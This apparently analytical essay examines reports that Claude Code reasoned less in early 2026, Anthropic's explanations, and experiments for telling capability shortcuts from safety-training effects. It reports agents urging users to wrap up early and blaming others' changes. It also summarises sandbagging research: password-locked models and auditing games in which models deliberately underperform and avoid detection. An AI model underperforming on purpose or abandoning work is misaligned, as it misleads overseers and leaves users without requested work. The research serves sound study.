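Vanik wrote a script that made Claude continue whenever its last message contained a phrase such as "good stopping point". The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The lack of earlier firings is weak evidence, because he wrote the script in response to the problem and it probably wasn't running earlier. The total of 173 is also uncertain, since the counts by date add up to 176 and the counts by category to 149.

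The other figure is an 80-fold increase in requests to Anthropic's servers from February to March, which the analysis attributes partly to failed attempts. For February, it counts 5,608 prompts from the user but only 1,498 requests, and each prompt normally requires at least one request. The February logs are therefore probably incomplete, and the true increase may have been much smaller.

### What Anthropic changed

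Cherny replied that the text was missing because of a display change that did not affect the reasoning. The signatures support this, because the estimated median length was about the same before the text disappeared (560 characters) as afterwards (600). He named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning. One was adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how much it reasons on each turn instead of having a fixed budget. The other was a lower default for effort, the setting that trades longer reasoning against speed and cost.

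On 23 April, Anthropic published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It confirmed the effort change and added two causes Cherny had not mentioned. The table combines the two accounts with the dates from the user's logs.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking becomes the default with Opus 4.6 | Less reasoning on some turns |
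| 3 or 4 March to 7 April | Default effort drops from high to medium | Less reasoning in general |
| 5 to 12 March | Reasoning text disappears from the logs | None on the reasoning itself |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug discards earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt limits the length of visible text | Lower coding quality |

The bug came from an attempt to save money on sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when the user returned. Instead, every later request made the server keep only the latest block of reasoning. The model lost its record of why it had made earlier changes, but measuring the length of new chains would not detect this because the model could still write a full-length chain on each turn.

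The length limit was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final responses to 100 words. It applied only to visible text, yet one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The models may use visible text to work through problems, or the instruction may have made them briefer in general. Anthropic had tested the prompt for several weeks without finding a problem, and discovered the drop only when it removed lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations.

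### The fall in February

The earliest cause Anthropic gives dates from 4 March, but more than nine tenths of the reported fall, from 2,200 to 720 characters, had happened by late February. The length limit can't have contributed, because it was introduced after the user's logs end on 1 April. The bug overlaps with only the last week of the logs.

Adaptive thinking fits the timing better because it became the default on 9 February, the day after the 2,200-character baseline ends. But Cherny ties that change to the launch of Opus 4.6, so some or all of the baseline may come from an earlier model. The analysis does not separate models, and the newer one may simply write shorter chains.

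In the discussion under bcherny's reply, noxa wrote that the problem persisted with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking turned off, but did not say when those settings took effect. If effort was already at maximum in early March, the new default would not have affected noxa's sessions, which would explain why the median barely moved after 4 March. If adaptive thinking was also off from the start, neither change explains the fall in February.

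Noxa's explanation was that Anthropic had reduced reasoning for subscribers without telling them. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models, and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that the company denied changing the effort level because of a shortage of computing power. Testing noxa's claim would require running the same prompts with the same model and settings on a subscription and through the API, which lets developers send requests without using Claude Code. Noxa did not report such a comparison.

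### Turns without any reasoning

The most specific evidence came from a different user, who sent Anthropic five transcripts. Cherny found that effort was set to high on every request. On some turns the model had invented facts, including a version number for the payment service Stripe and a list of software packages. It had written no reasoning on those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning to some turns.

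This comparison holds the user and effort setting constant, which Vanik's two-month analysis could not do. But it covers only five transcripts, chosen by someone who was complaining. The model should also have looked up the details it invented, so it may have skipped the lookup as much as the reasoning.

Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. In the same discussion, one user reported a huge improvement from doing so, but the user who had sent the transcripts reported similarly poor results. Neither ran a controlled comparison.

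Vanik's median would largely miss this problem, because it leaves out turns with no reasoning block. If a model reasons for 600 characters on half its turns and not at all on the rest, the median block length is still 600.

Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the problems lay in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. That is a fair reading of Anthropic's three causes, but it does not cover Cherny's finding, because with adaptive thinking the model itself determines how much it reasons.

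### How large the decline was

Measurements from outside Anthropic differ on the size of the decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites two. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. The head of another security company, TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code.

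The Veracode figures compare different models and don't include Opus 4.6, the model in most of the complaints, so they can't be used to tell whether one model got worse between February and April. TrustedSec's figure describes a change over time, but it combines defects, security problems and task completion, and Nolan doesn't explain how. Axios mentions another possibility, that users noticed the tool's flaws more as they got used to it. This could explain some complaints, but not an increase in edits to unread files.

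### Agents that wrap up early

Some users say that agents try to end long sessions before the work is done. In the bcherny discussion, the user robwwilliams wrote that Opus 4.6 repeatedly encouraged wrapping up in long conversations, and the user summarity reported remarks such as "this has taken too many turns" from Claude models in a different product. One explanation is that the model behaves as if its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in, is running out.

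Neither user recorded how much of the context window was left or what information the product gave the model about it. A third user, kator, told Claude about a deadline, and Claude then began suggesting putting work aside because only a few days remained. That behaviour is similar, but the cause would be information in the prompt rather than a full context window.

Such excuses were also rare in Vanik's logs. The model cited the length of the session in only 4 of the 149 categorised messages and mentioned a good place to stop in another 18. Much more often, it attributed a problem to someone else's changes (73 messages) or asked for permission to continue (40).

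Controlled experiments show that added context can shorten a reasoning chain, but ending a task early is a different behaviour. Researchers could test its cause directly by copying an unfinished session and changing only the statement of how much context remains. If the agent stops sooner when told that little is left, that information affects its decision. If it stops equally soon either way, its training, the system prompt or the session's content is a more likely cause.

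### Checks before blaming the model

Logs from real use can reveal problems that a developer's tests miss. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the complaints with its own evaluations, and users' reports helped it find the causes. But the logs are confounded, however many tool calls they contain, because the model, settings, prompts, display and workload all changed within two months. Claude Code also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists ten releases between 10 and 18 April.

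A user who suspects that a model has begun to reason less can rule out several other causes first:

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Record the model name, product version and date of each session | A new model or release coincided with the change |
| Log the raw requests to the server | The effort level, system prompt or handling of earlier reasoning changed |
| Compare token counts as well as displayed text | The reasoning is hidden, not short |
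| Count turns with no reasoning separately | An ordinary median conceals missing chains |
| Repeat the task in a fresh session | The old session had lost or accumulated context |
| Rerun a saved set of tasks several times | The change came from different work or normal variation |

Claude Code gained an option to log raw requests on 16 April, after most of the complaints. Reasoning token counts are harder to obtain, and Vanik's analysis includes a request that Anthropic report them separately. Because Anthropic charges for reasoning tokens, subtracting the tokens in the visible response from the billed output tokens gives a rough estimate of their number.

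Restarting the program can also help locate the problem. In *Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking is not thinking*, a post on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user reported that the model often skipped its reasoning altogether and that restarting Cursor usually fixed this for one or two requests. A restart on the user's computer cannot change the model's parameters, so the cause was more likely in the product or the session.

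Behavioural measures need the same caution. In April, Anthropic fixed a bug that made the model reread files it had just edited, and another that lost context when users resumed large sessions. The first bug would have increased the number of files read per edit even if the model's reasoning stayed the same.

The most informative check is to send the saved tasks to the same model through the API, with the effort level and prompt fixed. Anthropic states that its three product problems did not affect the API. If the reasoning returns to its earlier length there, the product is the likely cause. If it stays short, the model or the service that runs it becomes a more likely cause, provided the user has earlier API results for comparison.

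The available settings limit these comparisons. Willison writes in the release notes for his command-line tool that he removed the fixed thinking budget option when he added the Claude 5 models, and that one of them, Fable 5, always reasons. Users of the tool can therefore no longer compare adaptive reasoning with a fixed budget, and have to compare effort levels instead.

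## How to separate a capability-driven shortcut from a safety-training artefact

A model that skips steps because of its ability should give different results on certain tests from one that learned to be brief from safety examples. The table lists the expected results for a model that writes unusually short chains. "Parent" means the checkpoint before the suspect training.

| Explanation | Parent checkpoint | Harder problems | Harmless problems on sensitive topics | Extra context removed | Further reasoning forced |
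|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't need the steps | Longer chains, if the parent was weaker | Chains grow | Same as neutral problems | No change | No gain, since answers are already right |
| The model can't carry out the steps | Equally short or worse | Chains shrink further and accuracy falls | Same as neutral problems | No change | Little or no gain |
| Safety training | Full chains | Chains may stay short | Shorter than on neutral problems | No change | Gain, if the ability survives and the steps mattered |
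| Length collapse | Full chains | Chains stay short and accuracy falls | Same as neutral problems | No change | Gain only if the ability survives |
| Overload from added context | Also shorter in that context | Larger loss of accuracy | Same as neutral problems | Chains lengthen | Little gain until the context is gone |
| Product settings | Also short under those settings | Chains grow up to any limit | Same, unless a filter steps in | No change | Gain, if the settings cut useful steps |

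The first two rows are the two kinds of capability-driven shortcut, and harder problems separate them best. Safety training and length collapse are more difficult to tell apart. If a model learns from very short refusals to be brief about everything, its chains will be as short on neutral problems as on sensitive ones, and the parent will have full chains in both cases.

It makes sense to start with product checks and a clean prompt, which take only a few requests and may settle the question. Testing the parent model comes next, because if its chains are just as short, the later training isn't needed to explain them. Rodionov and colleagues made this comparison with Olmo 3, but its training stages differed in more than safety data. Training new models is worthwhile only after testing the parent has shown a difference. Fine-tuning a model to restore the missing behaviour should come last,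 because the result is the hardest to interpret.

### Three branches from one checkpoint

The decisive experiment makes three branches from the same checkpoint:

- The untouched branch gets no further training.
- The safety branch trains on harmful requests with safe responses.
- The control branch trains on harmless requests with chains as long as those in the safety data.

Each safety example needs a harmless counterpart with the same number of tokens in its reasoning chain and in its answer. If the safety data repeat one fixed sentence, as in *Safety Tax*, the control data should repeat one too. Both sets should come from the same writer, and both branches need the same learning rate, number of examples and number of passes through the data.

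A model can copy the length of its responses from its training text. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) reports that training on a set of long worked solutions led to responses that closely matched them in length and tone. It also reports that a base model's long responses often came from rambling, repetition or a failure to stop. The untouched branch's chains therefore need checking before they are used as the standard.

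Published controls usually change several things at once. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which reasoning training weakens a model's safety. Its control is a different mathematics dataset without the same reasoning tags, which, according to the paper, does not isolate response length. Xie and colleagues came closer to changing only one thing by comparing original safety data with a version the model had reworded, but both versions taught refusal.

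Researchers can also vary length within the safety data. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) ended each SafeChain prompt with an instruction to think for a number of tokens drawn at random from 0 to 4,000. The reward combined safety with a penalty related to length. With random targets, a harmful topic no longer signals that the chain should be short. If a safety branch trained this way still wrote less on sensitive topics, short training chains would be an unlikely cause.

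### Matched problems

All three branches then solve the same pairs of problems. In each pair, the numbers and the structure are identical, but one story is neutral and the other is safety-adjacent, meaning that it sounds dangerous but is harmless. For example:

- A decorator has 18 litres of paint and uses 2.5 litres per door. How many doors can she finish?
- A bomb disposal team has 18 litres of foam and uses 2.5 litres per device. How many devices can it treat?

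The answer is 7 in both cases, and neither solution helps anyone do harm.

For *SafeMath*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) had a model without safety training rewrite about 1,900 grade-school math problems to include harmful content. A judge model and human reviewers then checked that the mathematics still worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original and rewritten problems overlapped by 0.95 in mathematical tokens and 0.49 in other content words.

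Their dataset would need changes to be useful here. The current stories are harmful, so caution might be appropriate, and the problems take only two or three steps. The retold versions also have somewhat more complex sentences, which could affect chain length. The untouched branch is a check on this, since it should write about the same amount for both halves of a pair.

### A worked example

Suppose the experiment gives these average chain lengths. The numbers are invented.

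| Branch | Neutral problems | Safety-adjacent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 4,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Safety | 2,000 tokens | 800 tokens |
| Control | 2,100 tokens | 2,100 tokens |

On neutral problems, the safety branch writes half as much as the untouched branch but 95% as much as the control branch, which was trained on short chains with no harmful requests. Short training chains, rather than safety training, therefore explain almost all of the general loss. On safety-adjacent problems, the safety branch writes only 38% as much as the control branch. Short training chains can't explain that difference because both branches were trained on them.

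The ratio of these two ratios measures the topic-specific effect:

R = (S₂ / C₂) / (S₁ / C₁)

S is the average chain length in the safety branch and C the average in the control branch. The subscript 1 stands for neutral problems and 2 for safety-adjacent ones. R = (800 / 2,100) / (2,000 / 2,100) = 0.40. A value of 1 would mean the safety data shortened chains by the same proportion on both kinds of problem, relative to the control.

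The safety branch's chains on safety-adjacent problems are a fifth of their original length, and that loss splits into three factors:

800 / 4,000 = 0.525 × 0.95 × 0.40

The first factor is the effect of training on short chains, the second is any further general effect of the safety data, and the third is R.

R still doesn't identify which part of the safety content matters. The safety branch was trained on examples that paired dangerous-sounding words with short chains, so it may have learned to be brief whenever those words appear, without learning anything about refusal. Training a fourth branch on harmless questions about the same topics, with short chains and ordinary answers, could test this. If its chains also shrink on safety-adjacent problems, refusal isn't necessary for the effect.

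### How many problems and training runs

Chain length varies between attempts, so each branch should solve each problem several times, perhaps eight. Averaging those attempts gives four lengths for each pair of problems, which a researcher can use to calculate the natural logarithm of R for that pair.

Suppose this logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.6 across pairs (another invented figure). With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.06, and an estimate of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.45. The experiment would need about 250 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a true value of 0.9.

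Testing more problems can't correct for an unusual training run. Suppose the difference between the two problem sets, again in logarithms, has a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs of the same branch. With one run per branch, chance alone would often put R between 0.66 and 1.5, even with unlimited problems. Five runs per branch would narrow that range to roughly 0.8 to 1.2, which is enough to distinguish an R of 0.40 from chance but not an R of 0.9. A single run per branch also gives no estimate of how much runs vary.

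Very small datasets could make repeated runs practical. Xie and colleagues found that ten STAR-1 examples raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 98.2%. But the side effects depend on which examples the researcher chooses. The model answered 81.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest with all 959 R1-ACT examples, but 43.8% with ten examples that were all harmful requests.

### When several causes combine

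The safety branch's average of 800 tokens could conceal two different behaviours. Every chain may have shrunk to about 800 tokens, or the model may have left the chain empty on 60% of the problems and written its usual 2,000 tokens on the rest. The first pattern suggests less reasoning across the whole topic, while the second looks like a refusal habit that some problems trigger. Researchers should therefore report empty chains and refusals separately and look at the full distribution of lengths.

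Overload can also combine with safety training. A researcher can test for this by giving every branch the same problems with and without a long irrelevant text. Suppose the text shortens the untouched branch's chains from 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and the safety branch's from 2,000 to 1,400. Both branches keep 70% of their length, so the two causes appear to act independently. If the safety branch's chains fell to 700 tokens instead, they would keep only 35%, which would suggest that safety training had made the branch more sensitive to added context.

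Safety training may also remove a step that the model no longer needs, in which case the training caused the omission and the model's ability made it harmless. The three branches address only the cause, so finding out whether the omission matters takes further tests.

### Does the model need the missing reasoning?

A change in accuracy gives a first indication of which explanation applies. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, STAR-1 roughly halved the output length of both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on difficult science questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 57.3%, but Qwen3-14B's fell from 63.1% to 56.3%. Similar shortening can therefore come with a substantial loss of accuracy in one model and none in another.

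If accuracy has fallen, the next step is to extend the reasoning, for example with the "Wait" sentence that Rodionov and colleagues used. All three branches should get the same extension, because more reasoning may help any model. If the safety branch gains much more than the others and catches up with them, it still has the ability, and stopping early caused the errors. If it doesn't catch up, the training may have damaged the ability, or the model may have filled the extra space with useless text.

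Deleting steps tests the opposite case, in which accuracy has held up. The researcher takes a complete chain from the untouched branch, removes the step that the safety branch usually omits and any later sentences that reveal its result, and has the safety branch answer from what remains. If the answer is still right, the model can do without the written step on that problem. Repeating the test with different numbers would help rule out a memorised answer.

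### Restoring a suppressed ability

If neither test settles the question, a researcher can fine-tune the safety branch on a few examples and see whether the lost behaviour returns. This can be useful because, as *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out, accuracy at a single moment in training can't show whether knowledge was erased or hidden.

The clearest evidence comes from models whose abilities researchers had deliberately hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance.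 Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

Most of these models were first trained to have the ability and then trained to hide it. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch to perform well only with the password, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. The amount of data needed to restore an ability therefore depends partly on how the training hid it.

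Studies of unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, support the same conclusion. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested methods on knowledge from pretraining and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method that had left the model's other abilities largely intact. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), training on general web text restored performance on biology questions, usually within 100 steps. This is stronger evidence of suppression than recovery after training on biology text would be, because the training did not target the missing knowledge.

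### Why recovery may be new learning

Fine-tuning can also improve a model that was not deliberately underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify those models. Training on one correct demonstration of a test restored the performance of every underperforming model. But it also raised the accuracy of one of the other models by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the second team wrongly continued to suspect that model.

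The size of a recovery can also mislead. One underperforming model, Oak, improved by 35 points on a set of computer security tasks after training on a single demonstration, but by only 13 points when given its password. Training had evidently done more than remove the underperformance. Tic-tac-toe was an extreme case. Most models improved, some to near 100%, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

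It is easier to test whether a model has kept a fact than whether it has kept a skill. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained a model on a second task until its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Retraining on half of the first task's data brought accuracy on the other half back to at least 96%. The paper argues that the model must have kept the facts in that other half, since the retraining data didn't contain them. This argument doesn't carry over to reasoning, because a model can learn a method from one set of problems and apply it to another.

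Even the number of examples is an imperfect guide. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that one example can remove a great deal of uncertainty about a rule. They propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs from its training data:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

EDL stands for excess description length. Each ℓ is the model's prediction error on a training example just before it learns from that example, n is the number of training examples, and L is the trained model's average error on new examples. If the errors are measured in bits, so is EDL.

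Suppose two models train on 100 examples. Both start with an average error of 3 bits per example and end at 1 bit, but one reaches 1 bit after five examples and the other after sixty. Their scores are 5 × 2 = 10 bits and 60 × 2 = 120 bits. The first model needed much less information to reach the same result, which is consistent with it already having the ability. However, no fixed score separates an existing ability from a newly learned one, and learning the answer format also adds to the score.

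*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that the training method also doesn't show whether a behaviour is new. Supervised fine-tuning can teach new behaviour, and reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely.

Comparing the three branches makes recovery easier to interpret. If all three get the same few examples, the gain in the untouched branch shows how much the examples improve a model that has no safety training to undo. A much larger gain in the safety branch suggests that safety training suppressed the skill, although a model might also relearn a damaged skill quickly. The examples should not contain long reasoning chains, because any branch could copy their length. If full chains return after training on unrelated text, it is much less likely that the model learned them anew.

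### What an outsider can conclude

Most people who notice a short reasoning chain have no access to the parent model or the training data, so how well they can tell the two explanations apart depends on what the developer provides.

| Access | What a user can test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Accuracy and refusals on matched problems | Whether the chain is short or hidden |
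| Reasoning token counts | Chain length by topic, context and effort setting | How long the parent's chains were |
| Model weights | All of these, plus forced reasoning and new branches | What the developer's own data did |

Token counts are enough to find a topic-specific effect. In the worked example, an outsider testing only the safety branch would see 2,000 tokens on neutral problems and 800 on safety-adjacent ones, a ratio of 0.40. This equals R because the control branch wrote the same amount on both sets. But the outsider would miss the general loss, not knowing that the chains had once been 4,000 tokens long. A product filter could also produce the difference between topics.

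A public relative of the model can partly stand in for the parent. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, which censored about 13% of them. This suggests that much of the censorship is specific to R1. However, the researchers chose the prompts because R1 censors them, so almost any other model would have censored fewer of them. A fairer comparison would also include prompts that V3 censors.

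An outsider with access to a model's weights can change its chain of thought directly. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-70B often stopped reasoning immediately when it refused a sensitive topic, and Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found similar behaviour in other models distilled from R1. When researchers forced the 70B model to leave its chain empty on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three. An empty chain is therefore rarely enough to cause a refusal, and the sensitive topic probably triggers both the empty chain and the refusal.

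Tests that don't involve training the model have clear limits. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' contest, the investigators could read outputs, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. One underperforming model had learned to imitate a weaker model, and its transcripts did not reveal this. An accidental effect of safety training should be easier to find, because nobody has tried to hide it. But if safety training reduces reasoning uniformly, the outputs alone may still look like those of a less capable model.

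An outsider with the weights can also train new safety and control branches from the released model. If the safety branch becomes brief on the same topics, safety data can produce that behaviour in this model. The experiment can't establish that the developer's data did so. The released model may also already be so brief on those topics that more safety training changes little.
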